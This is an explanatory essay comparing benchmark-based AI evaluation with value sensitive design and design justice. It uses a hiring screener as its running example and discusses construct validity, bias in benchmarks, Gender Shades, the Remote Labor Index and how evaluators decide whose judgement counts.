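# Evaluating AI by Values and Justice Instead of Benchmarks

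## What benchmarks, value sensitive design and design justice are

Evaluating an AI system means using evidence to judge whether it is good enough for some purpose. In most AI research the evidence is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that every system attempts under the same rules. In a smaller body of work, researchers start with what the people affected by a system care about and whether it treats them justly, and then choose their tests. Most of their methods come from value sensitive design, which computing researchers began in the 1990s, and design justice, which grew out of community organising in the 2010s. Both started as ways of designing technology, so they need some adaptation when used to judge a finished product.

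One example is a hiring screener, software that predicts from an application how well a candidate would do in a job. Employers use the prediction to filter or rank applicants. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) list hiring, lending, criminal justice and medicine as fields where such predictions inform decisions about people.

### Benchmarks and construct validity

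*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets and a metric, adopted together by a community of researchers as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset represents a task or ability. The metric is a rule for counting successes and failures and reducing the count to a single number.

Suppose a vendor takes ten old job applications from a company whose recruiters invited five of the applicants to interview and rejected the other five. The applications and their outcomes form the dataset. The metric is accuracy, the share of applications on which a screener makes the same decision as the recruiters. Screener A agrees with them on eight and scores 80%. Screener B agrees on seven and scores 70%. A ranks above B, and if no other program has done better, researchers would call A the "state of the art" on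 this benchmark. Real benchmarks have many more items, but the arithmetic is often no more complicated.

Benchmarking is older than modern AI. Raji and colleagues trace it to how buyers chose computers. In 1962 the Auerbach Corporation began testing machines on standard prototype tasks, so buyers did not have to weigh every feature of every vendor's product. In the 1980s Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted a similar arrangement for speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors trained their programs on the same public data and submitted them to a referee for scoring. Researchers who had been updating their results twice a year could now check an idea every hour. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, and a company's claim that its product has improved is easier to check when the test is not the company's own.

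Screener A's 80% measures agreement with past recruiters, but the vendor will probably want to tell customers that A finds good employees. The gap between those two claims is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed a way to assess tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that represents it and the metric that scores the task. A problem with any of the three can weaken the benchmark's validity. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric counts answers that exactly match the correct one.

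Psychologists have names for several of the ways to check it, and the screener illustrates them well enough:

- Content validity concerns coverage. If the job needs patience with customers and the applications contain only exam grades, the dataset leaves out part of what the vendor claims to measure.
- Predictive validity concerns later performance. The vendor would have to follow the people hired and see whether high scorers did the job better.
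- Ecological validity concerns the setting. A screener may do well on tidy old files and badly on the applications that arrive on a Monday morning.
- Convergent and discriminant validity concern other tests. Scores should track other good measures of suitability, and should not track something else, such as how expensive the applicant's school was.

Researchers often skip these checks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a general habit of reporting benchmark results as if they were the same as a model's capabilities. Even if A's score did measure suitability for the job, an applicant might still object that the employer gave no reasons for a rejection, or that the software used information the applicant had never agreed to share. A better accuracy test would not answer either complaint.

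### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her colleagues have been developing value sensitive design (VSD) since the mid-1990s as a way to account for human values throughout the design of a technology. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) gives a working definition of a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on moral and ethical concerns. The quoted phrase is broad enough to cover both a recruiter's wish for one-page CVs and an applicant's privacy. The emphasis on ethics helps distinguish the two, but the investigator still has to argue why the first is a preference and the second a value.

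VSD combines three kinds of investigation, which Friedman and colleagues call conceptual, empirical and technical.

A conceptual investigation is largely desk work, in which the investigator asks which values are at stake, what each one means, and whom the system affects. VSD distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who do not use it but are affected by it. Recruiters are direct stakeholders of a hiring screener. Applicants are often indirect stakeholders, because the software scores their CVs but they never use it. A later section covers disputes over who counts as a stakeholder. The investigator also needs working definitions. "A fair chance" might mean that a person reads every application, or that equally qualified candidates receive equal scores, and each definition needs a different test. Some conflicts already appear at this stage. For example,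 the employer wants to get through 2,000 applications by Friday, while the applicants want someone to read theirs with care. This is a value tension, in which serving one value, or one group's values, makes it harder to serve another.

An empirical investigation studies the people concerned through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, point out that this work can expose differences between what people say they do and what they do. Recruiters may say in an interview that the score is only one factor among several, but a week of observation might show that they never open a file below the cut-off. In that case, the software is making the decision, regardless of the company's written policy.

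A technical investigation focuses on the technology itself. It assumes, as Simon and colleagues explain, that any design supports some values and activities more readily than others. For example, recruiters will find it hard to explain a rejection if a screener gives them only a number, and easier if it records which parts of an application raised or lowered the score. The investigator can examine such properties in an existing product or build a new one around them.

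The conceptual, empirical and technical investigations in value sensitive design are iterative, so findings from one can change the others. For example, if applicants tell an investigator in interviews that they worry about an employment gap from years spent caring for a parent, the investigator adds that concern to the conceptual work and then tests how the software scores two applications that are identical except for the gap.

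Friedman and her frequent co-author David Hendry have insisted that VSD is set apart by its "design stance", its interest in making better things rather than only criticising existing ones. People can still use VSD for evaluation. Friedman and colleagues describe technical investigation as including the retrospective analysis of existing technology, and conceptual and empirical investigations work much the same way before and after a launch. They also want human values to join reliability, efficiency and correctness as criteria by which people may judge a system poor and its designers negligent. In 1996, Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that freedom from bias should be one of the standards for any computer system used in society.

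Friedman and Nissenbaum's account of bias gives a good reason to keep evaluating a system after it has been designed. As Simon and colleagues summarise it, the account separates three sources of bias. Preexisting bias comes from people and institutions, as when a screening system learns from the choices of prejudiced recruiters. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, including attempts to quantify things that are hard to quantify. Emergent bias arises only in use, because society's values have changed or because the actual users differ from those the designers had in mind, so even careful design can't catch all of it.

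An evaluator who arrives after a system is built can change less than its designer could. The employer has already bought the screener, the vendor may refuse to let outsiders examine it, and the easiest time to change it has passed. Value sensitive design can help the evaluator find out what is wrong with a finished system, but it gives them no power to make the owner fix it.

### Design justice

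On 21 June 2015, thirty designers, artists, technologists and community organisers met at the Allied Media Conference in Detroit to discuss shared principles for design justice. The Design Justice Network grew out of that meeting and publishes the ten resulting principles, last revised in 2018. The network's founding concern is that the people most harmed by design decisions tend to have the least influence over them. Several of the principles bear directly on evaluation. Signatories commit to centring the voices of those directly affected, putting a design's impact on a community ahead of the designer's intentions, treating the designer as a facilitator rather than an expert, and looking for what already works locally before proposing anything new.

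Sasha Costanza-Chock, a scholar and designer who belongs to the network, turned these commitments into a framework for analyzing how design distributes benefits and burdens between groups. The framework borrows sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's idea of a "matrix of domination", in which race, class, gender and other systems of power interlock. In the Berkman Klein Center's *designing ai justice* (2019), Costanza-Chock says that design justice "goes beyond fairness" because it aims to transform oppressive systems, not merely to stop technology from reproducing them. *Resistance Technologies* (2025) presents the framework as a way to evaluate whether a design dismantles or reproduces inequality, without assuming there is a single correct design.

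In a case that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made famous, Black women sued General Motors for discrimination and lost. The court reasoned that the company hired both women and Black people, although the women were white and the Black people were men. An evaluator who checks a hiring screener for sex and then separately for race can make the same mistake and miss discrimination against Black women.

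VSD and design justice overlap a good deal. Friedman and colleagues, too, ask designers to be open about their own values and to justify leaving any group out. The larger difference is who decides. In a typical VSD study of the screener, a research team would interview job seekers and then interpret the interviews itself. Under design justice, the job seekers whom hiring practices most often shut out would choose the questions and make the final decisions about the answers. They might also reach a conclusion that no benchmark score can express, that the employer should not use a screener at all.

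Design justice also considers harm that has no obvious culprit. The political theorist Iris Marion Young used "structural injustice" for harm to a group that arises when many people pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules, and that none of them needs to intend. If every large employer in a city buys the same screener, they might all reject people with gaps in their work history, even though each purchase was defensible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, some philosophers object that calling something an injustice expresses a grievance, which makes sense only against somebody culpable. Evaluators face a similar practical difficulty, since a finding of structural injustice may leave it unclear who has to act.

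The principles are commitments without a procedure. They do not specify how many people to consult or how much burden is too much, so an evaluator must decide. *AMINA* (2026) is one recent attempt, using design justice to assess whether AI tools support or undermine marginalised immigrant nonprofits. It warns that even well-intentioned efforts to make an organisation's informal work visible to a software system can bring surveillance as well as recognition.

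### Three senses of justice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its core definition of justice, the constant will to give each person their due, from the Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law. People mean at least three different things when they call an AI system unjust.

Fair distribution concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. For a screener, that covers who gets interviews and who suffers from its mistakes.

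Fair procedure concerns how a decision is made, apart from its result. A rejected applicant can reasonably ask whether the employer used reliable information, applied the same rules to everyone and allowed an appeal, even if the rejection was correct.

Recognition concerns whether people have equal standing. Engelmann and Susser take their account of it from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that social arrangements should let all adults "interact with one another as peers". A screener that described applicants with a certain accent as unprofessional would deny them recognition even if some of them got the job.

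Economic harm and unequal standing can occur separately. Fraser gives the example of a Black banker on Wall Street who has plenty of money but still lacks equal standing, and cannot get a taxi to stop. A factory that closes because production has moved abroad can ruin its workers without anyone holding them in contempt.

Even fair distribution is contested. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026) sets out six rival conceptions of justice from Western philosophy, which differ over what is owed, to whom, and on what basis. On the free-market conception, whatever voluntary exchange produces is just, so an employer's choice of screener raises no special problem. A socialist would look at who needs work, and a utilitarian at total well-being. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka worry that researchers who don't state what they mean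 by justice adopt some conception by default. Design justice is closest to what they call "social justice", which stresses the ability of marginalised groups to voice their own needs, and a reader who holds another conception may reject its conclusions for that reason alone.

People who agree that a program should be fair can still disagree about how to measure fairness. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that the program was about equally accurate for both groups. Both measures of fairness were plausible, so choosing between them was a judgement about justice.

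The table compares the three approaches in their typical form, though actual projects often mix them.

| Approach | Object | Evidence | Judge | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Performance on a fixed set of tasks | Answers to test items, scored by a metric | The makers of the benchmark, who choose the items, the correct answers and the metric | A score and a ranking |
| Value sensitive design | A technology in its setting, and the values at stake for direct and indirect stakeholders | Conceptual analysis, interviews, surveys, observation and examination of the technology | Usually the investigating team, drawing on what stakeholders say | An account of which values the system supports or hinders, where they conflict and what to change |
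| Design justice | The distribution of benefits, burdens and decisions, including whether to have the system at all | Lived experience, community knowledge and outcomes for the most burdened groups | The people most affected | A verdict on whether the system reproduces inequality, with demands for change or a refusal |

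## Deciding whether a benchmark can answer the question

Before choosing a method, an evaluator has to identify the question to be answered. An employer considering a hiring screener might ask which of two products agrees more often with its recruiters, or whether either one rejects older applicants at a higher rate than younger ones. A benchmark can answer these questions about how often something happens if its items are similar enough to the employer's real applications. The employer might also ask whether its recruiters' past choices are worth copying, or whether the hours a screener saves justify a few more wrongful rejections. Adding test items won't settle these questions, because people can agree on every score and still disagree about the answers.

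Many questions combine facts and values. For example, "Is the screener fair to disabled applicants?" is partly about how often the software rejects disabled people who could do the job, and partly about what an employer owes them. The evaluator can separate the two and look for a benchmark that covers the factual part, though a good one may not exist.

### How well benchmarks measure what they name

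Bean and colleagues looked for evidence of construct validity in 445 benchmarks for large language models. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, an OpenAI model narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded how its makers defined what they were measuring, where the items came from, how they were scored and what the makers claimed.

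Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore measured something whose meaning was disputed or unstated. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items entirely from whatever data was easy to get. Using convenient data can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, examiners who ban calculators pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses their questions won't predict how a model copes with awkward numbers.

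Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Such checks matter for the made-up screeners in the previous section, because the vendor compared them on only ten applications. A standard 95% confidence interval around screener A's 80% runs from about 44% to 97%, so its lead over B could easily be luck.

Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid. The rest may still be good tests, since a lack of evidence for validity doesn't show that a test fails. Bean and colleagues call GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, "generally valid" for its stated purpose, although its makers published no analysis of the errors and later models have probably seen some of its questions in training. They are more concerned about people treating a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Two people coding the same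 paper for the review agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that gave unusable rankings, and asked whether tests with the same label put the models in a similar order. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge ranked the models so similarly that the two could hardly be told apart. Pairs of safety benchmarks that both tested for bias, or both tested for refusing harmful requests, often agreed weakly or not at all, so a buyer who chose the "least biased" model on one benchmark might have chosen a different model on another. In one analysis, a shared way of scoring answers predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject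 did.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias test whose accuracy score companies report when they release a model. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses questions written to expose prejudice along nine social dimensions relevant to the United States. Some questions come with too little information to answer. For example, one passage says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A sexist model might choose John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning, and a sexist model that reasons better could still answer correctly. Across the 53 models, rankings on BBQ accuracy did match rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies report it less often.

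BBQ is also specific to the United States, so an employer in Seoul would learn little from it. *KoBBQ* (2023) adapts it for Korea by keeping some items, changing the target group in others, removing some and adding four categories of prejudice that BBQ lacked.

Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made. "Bias" may cover several things that needn't correlate. Some tests also worked as intended. Models that did well on benchmarks for "over-refusal", which count how often a model turns down harmless requests, tended to do badly on benchmarks for refusing harmful ones.

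### Who appears in the questions

A benchmark can measure a skill accurately but mostly with questions about one part of the world. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) studied 30 widely used tests in which a model answers questions or reads a passage. They read the papers that introduced the tests. For 20 of the datasets, they also matched the people and places in the questions to Wikidata, a public database, to look up gender, occupation, religion and location.

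Men outnumbered women in every dataset that drew on Wikipedia. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". The person's gender usually had no bearing on the answer. The United States accounted for 56% of the locations in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and the United Kingdom for 9%. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data to check. All but one of the 30 benchmarks were in English only.

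Information about the makers was scarce. Of the 29 benchmarks that used human annotators, 17 came with no demographic details about them, and none listed their age, gender or ethnicity. Kraft and colleagues therefore couldn't test whether a narrow group of makers leads to a narrow set of questions, though they suspect it does.

How much the skew matters depends on what people claim the score measures. DROP, a reading test, consists largely of passages about American football games and history, so a shortage of women in it is unsurprising. It may be a good test of whether a model can add up touchdowns, but it becomes misleading when someone cites it as a measure of reading in general. Kraft and colleagues didn't test whether models that do well on skewed benchmarks serve anyone worse, but a simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a test has 90 questions about the United States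 and 10 about Kenya, and a model gets 90% of the American questions right and 40% of the Kenyan ones. Its overall score is 85%, but a school in Nairobi that bought it because of that score could find that it gets most questions about Kenya wrong.

### The argument that benchmarking is unjust

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) use these findings to argue that benchmarking, as AI researchers and companies now practise it, is a form of injustice, and that better tests alone would not fix it.

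Benchmark scores acquire authority when buyers, journalists and regulators use them to decide which systems are good or safe. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, which Branford and Kraft read as a demand for benchmarking. A single tool can also define a concept for a whole field. Many researchers measured "toxic" language with a benchmark that relied on Perspective API, an automated scoring service, and so adopted its idea of what counts as toxic.

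A high rank brings citations, customers and public trust, so laboratories build systems to suit the tests. Competing has become very expensive, and most of the rewards go to organisations that are already rich. Some of these organisations have bent the rules. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid the research organisation Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then advertised its o3 model's score on it. The two organisations did not disclose the funding until o3 was announced, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

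Branford and Kraft draw on Iris Marion Young to explain why this is unjust as well as regrettable. Young's idea of structural injustice also underlies design justice. She held that injustice disables people through oppression, in which social institutions stop them from developing their abilities and expressing themselves, and through domination, in which institutions shut them out of decisions about their own actions. Branford and Kraft think benchmarking may involve domination too, but they leave that argument for another time because it would require a long account of how AI companies lobby governments.

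Young divided oppression into five "faces". Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking and see only an indirect link to the fifth, violence.

- Exploitation is a regular transfer of one group's effort to another group's benefit. Researchers in many places work to raise scores on the same tests, and companies with the most computing power and customers are best placed to profit from what they learn. Low-paid workers who write and label test items are a more familiar example.
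- Marginalisation keeps people out of useful participation. A university team may lack the money to compete at all. Researchers who work on less widely supported languages can compete, but they get little attention when the famous tests are in English.
- Powerlessness is taking part without any authority over the terms. Researchers chase targets that somebody else set, and members of the public have to trust scores that they have no means of checking.
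- Cultural imperialism makes one group's outlook the norm and everyone else's a departure from it. Questions about American presidents pass as general knowledge, for instance, while questions about Kenyan ones look like a regional speciality.

The remaining step is to ask who is responsible. Branford and Kraft use the political theorist Maeve McKeown's distinction between three kinds of structural injustice. It is pure when it results from many people acting acceptably, with no ill intent and no plan to profit from the result. It is avoidable when powerful agents could change the situation but fail to, as when a rich state could end homelessness and doesn't. It is deliberate when powerful agents keep it going for their own gain. McKeown's example is multinational companies that lobby governments to hold down wages in garment factories.

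Branford and Kraft classify benchmarking as an avoidable structural injustice, because its harms are now foreseeable and the large laboratories have enough influence to reduce them. It can look like a pure structural injustice, since nobody designed the race and most people in it mean well. The classification partly answers the earlier question of who has to act on a finding of structural injustice. On McKeown's account, those with the power to change an unjust structure have a moral responsibility to do so, even if they didn't create it.

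### How far the argument holds

"Oppression" is a strong word for what happens to researchers whose models don't rank first. Young had in mind groups such as women, Black Americans, disabled people and the working class, whose disadvantages last most of their lives. A computer scientist with a doctorate and a salary can never rank first and still have considerable freedom and status. Branford and Kraft concede that such researchers resemble the "professionals" whom Young contrasted with the powerless, but reply that the researchers still have little say over the standards that govern their careers. That is true of most people in most professions, and "unfair competition" seems an adequate name for it.

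Young's concept fits other groups in the argument much better. Someone who labels test answers for low and unstable pay, under rules set by a client, is close to her own examples. So are speakers of languages that developers neglect because supporting them doesn't raise scores on any prominent test, at least if the neglect adds to other disadvantages. But *The Benchmark Trap* is a work of theory and contains no new data on how any of these groups fare. Only studies of data workers and neglected users could show how much of their trouble comes from benchmarks rather than from the cost of computing or the usual incentive to serve rich markets.

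The case against benchmarks also depends on how the rankings compare with what would replace them. Without public tests, buyers would probably rely more on brand names and demonstrations to choose between systems. That might well be worse for a small laboratory, which can at least point to a score now. Branford and Kraft would answer that the leaderboards already reflect money more than ingenuity, but both things could be true.

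The charge that some of the harm is avoidable is more convincing, provided it is about particular acts. A company that stopped publishing scores would lose business to rivals, so it is hard to blame any one company for continuing to publish them. But a company could, at little cost, report results separately for each language, state who paid for a benchmark, and test the same model that it sells.

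Branford and Kraft also argue that, since so many scores are invalid, people should be sceptical of claims that models have something close to human reasoning or knowledge. They call such claims a myth that suits the companies. But an invalid score is poor evidence for or against an ability, and there is other evidence of what AI can do. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and a proof can be checked line by line without a leaderboard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page for its most capable generally available model, describes software engineering jobs that the model works on for days. A vendor has reason to exaggerate what its product can do, but the general ability is not in doubt.

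Scores can nevertheless exaggerate how useful a capable system will be. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The two leading models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The models have real abilities, but a top ranking is still a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job. Neither fact shows whether a screener treated a job applicant fairly.

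### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks remain popular partly because the alternatives are slow. Desai and colleagues used roughly 1,050 hours of high-end chip time to study nearly 3,000 pairings of model and benchmark. No team could conduct interviews about each of those models, let alone repeat them whenever a company released a new version. Benchmarks also give every system the same items, so a reader can compare this year's system with last year's, and a sceptic can rerun the test and catch a false claim. Critics of benchmarks depend on this too; Desai and colleagues found the trouble with BBQ by running benchmarks.

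Some benchmarks have also done a lot for justice. The best-known is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru found that two existing collections of test faces were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so a program could fail on darker skin and still score well. They assembled a new set of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, classified each face by gender and by skin type using a scale from dermatology, and counted the errors for each combination.

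| Program | Error rate, all faces | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% |

A buyer who saw only the first column might have been satisfied with any of the three. Separate figures for men and women, or for lighter and darker skin, would still have understated the problem, a version of the court's mistake in the General Motors case.

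All three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the programs again and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests that public embarrassment helped, although five companies are too few to prove it. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd and under pressure from several sources, including *Gender Shades*, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on police use of theirs.

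"Gender Shades" worked because Buolamwini and Gebru had a question that a benchmark could settle. Almost everybody agrees that a program sold as accurate should not fail one group forty times as often as another. The study had much less bearing on whether police should scan faces in a crowd, since some of the people most exposed to that practice would rather the software stayed bad at recognising them. It also used only two gender labels, which left no way to ask whether software should guess anyone's gender at all.

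### Realistic work and who gains from it

One common response to criticism of benchmarks is to make them more realistic. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, goes further in this direction than most. It uses 240 projects, most of them real jobs that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through a task by itself, gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

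The index has far better content and ecological validity than a multiple-choice quiz, but it takes much more human time. At an average of 11.4 minutes per judgement, assessing one agent on the 230 projects in the private test set takes about 130 hours. Automated judging hasn't worked so far. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, automated judges overrated one model nearly threefold, partly because they failed to open the files and inspect them properly.

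In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. By the middle of 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The trend is harder to interpret because the conditions also changed. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* credits stronger supporting software as well as newer models, and 新智元 reports a spending limit per project of $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for its rivals. Even so, the rise over about thirteen months is too large to dismiss.

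A freelance animator might reasonably ask what this will do to her income, which the index was not designed to measure. Mazeika and colleagues do have a monetary measure, "autoflation", which is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if buyers use the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI, for each one. Suppose three projects cost $200 each when freelancers do them, and an AI agent can do one acceptably for $20. The total drops from $600 to $420, so autoflation is 30%. The client has saved $180, the AI company has earned $20, and a freelancer has lost a $200 job. Autoflation reflects only the client's saving, so it would be 30% whether the freelancer found better work the next day or fell behind on the rent.

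The choice of judge has a similar effect. Evaluators take the position of a reasonable client, which is sensible for finding out whether work would sell, but it means that nobody in the test speaks for the person who used to do the work. Most of the projects came from freelancers, who sold samples of their past work for $15 to $200 each, $41 on average. Those samples set the standard that the machines have to meet. The freelancers agreed to the price, and most had already been paid once by a client, so on the free-market conception of justice the deal was fair. Someone concerned with who bears the burden of automation might also ask whether the freelancers understood what the samples were for and whether they should share in the gains, questions that more lifelike projects would not answer.

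### A rule for choosing

Before choosing a method, an evaluator can imagine that the system gets a perfect score on the best available benchmark and ask what the people affected would still argue about.

A benchmark is enough if people who accepted its results would have nothing left to argue about. For example, a court reporter comparing two transcription programs mainly wants to know which makes fewer mistakes on recordings like hers. The evaluator still has to check that the test items resemble the real cases, that there are enough of them to tell the systems apart, and that results are reported separately for any group the system might fail. If no existing test passes those checks, collecting a few hundred local cases is often better than relying on scores from a well-known benchmark.

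If a benchmark result would leave the argument mostly unchanged, the evaluator should start with values and leave the benchmark out. Even a screener that predicted job performance perfectly would not satisfy applicants who object to an employer scoring their private messages. Their dispute with the employer is about what it may do, which has little to do with accuracy.

In most serious cases a perfect score would settle only part of the dispute, so the evaluator needs both a benchmark and work on values. The work on values should come first, because it determines what is worth measuring. For example, the evaluator can turn applicants' worry about employment gaps into a criterion and test it on a thousand pairs of applications. In some projects the affected people write the test items themselves. If the evaluator starts with the benchmark because its scores already exist, the vendor has usually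 decided what matters before anyone has asked the applicants.

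## Choosing whose judgement counts

An evaluator who starts with values has to decide whom to ask. An employer can easily interview its own recruiters about a hiring screener. Rejected applicants take longer to find, and people who gave up partway through the online form may have left no contact details. If the evaluator asks whoever is easiest to reach, the recruiters' idea of a good screener will probably become the standard.

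People can have different kinds of claims on an evaluation. A young child whose mother is looking for work has interests that count, but no opinion of the software. A retired employment judge may have a useful opinion but nothing to gain or lose. A legislature may have the authority to ban the product even though it never affects the legislature's members personally. Many disputes about stakeholders arise because the word "stakeholder" can mean someone with a right to be considered, a right to be consulted or a right to decide.

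### Drawing up the list and giving reasons

In value sensitive design (VSD), Friedman and colleagues suggest drafting a list of stakeholders at a desk, then correcting it by talking to people. Direct stakeholders are usually easy to name because they use the system. Indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it, are harder to identify, so Friedman and colleagues advise writing down as many groups as possible before cutting any. In one VSD project, on a phone app for bus passengers, researchers identified bus drivers as important indirect stakeholders. In another, researchers gave people in windowless offices a live view of the outside. The view might benefit the office workers, but it might also intrude on the privacy and security of people walking past, especially women.

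The investigator then notes how each group could gain or lose, and defines the groups clearly enough to handle awkward cases, such as a person who belongs to several. An urban planner who uses a simulation to compare transport plans is a direct stakeholder, and she is also an indirect one if she lives in the area the plans will change.

Few projects can consult everyone. Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to indirect stakeholders whom the technology affects strongly, particularly if there is a moral issue, or to large groups whom it affects somewhat. This doesn't settle which of the two should come first. Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 30 disabled applicants a year and makes 3,000 other people fill in a longer form. Both groups qualify, so an evaluator who can run only one round of interviews has to choose between them.

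Friedman and colleagues expect investigators to "legitimate" their choices, which means giving an argument or evidence for including a group. The reasons for leaving a group out can be just as important. If those reasons are in writing, someone whom the evaluator left out can at least dispute them. Part of such a record for the screener might look like this:

| Group | Connection to the screener | Decision | Reason |
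|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | They use the scores every day | Interview and observe | They know how a score turns into a rejection |
| Applicants with gaps in their work history | The software scores them | Interview first | A wrongful rejection costs them a job, and they have few other chances |
| People who saw that software would judge them and didn't apply | It may have put them off | Look for them through job centres | The employer's records leave them out |
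| Current staff | They work with whoever gets hired | Short survey | The group is large and the effect is mild |
| The vendor's shareholders | They profit from each sale | Record the interest, don't consult | Their profit has no bearing on whether the employer treats applicants fairly |

People on the list may still find it risky to speak. A junior recruiter, for example, may not want to criticise a product that her manager chose. Friedman and colleagues describe the same problem for assembly-line workers, and ask investigators to let less powerful people contribute with as little risk as possible. Here, that could mean interviewing recruiters away from the office and keeping their names out of the report.

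The definition of an indirect stakeholder is so broad that in theory it could cover everyone on Earth. Later work on VSD therefore uses the term "key" stakeholders for those "who are or will be significantly implicated by the technology" (quoted in Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026, *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*). The investigator decides what is significant, and Ajmani and colleagues think this leaves too much to the investigator's intuition.

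### The prison owner and the alien legislator

A thought experiment, as Ajmani and colleagues use the term, is an argument that sets out its premises, imagines a case, changes one feature of it and follows the logic to a conclusion. Their case is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which judges use in deciding sentences. They take two premises from VSD:

1. A person is a stakeholder if and only if the person interacts with the tool or the tool affects the person.
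2. A person's perspective should be valued in the design if and only if the person is a stakeholder.

The person's social role is the feature that changes. A judge uses the tool and is therefore a stakeholder whose perspective should be valued, as almost anyone would expect.

The person could also be the owner of a for-profit prison. If the tool overestimates the risk of reoffending, courts may send more people to prison and the owner will earn more. The tool affects him, so he is a stakeholder, and by the second premise his perspective should be valued too. Yet most people would be reluctant to ask him what makes a prediction good. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that the definition is over-inclusive because it does not distinguish a financial interest from a moral claim.

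A legislator raises the opposite problem. She never uses the tool, and it probably doesn't affect her much, so the definition excludes her from a matter of public policy. One could argue that it does affect her because unhappy voters may remove her, but that wouldn't apply if she held her seat for life. If she counts because she might one day stand trial herself, then everyone counts, and a corrupt legislator counts for more than an honest one because she is more likely to end up in court.

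To avoid these arguments, Ajmani and colleagues invent a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have properly elected to make policy for them. It lives several light-years away, nothing on Earth can affect it, and it doesn't care what happens here. Under the two premises, its perspective has no place in the design. If that seems wrong, something besides use and effect must matter, and they suggest legitimacy.

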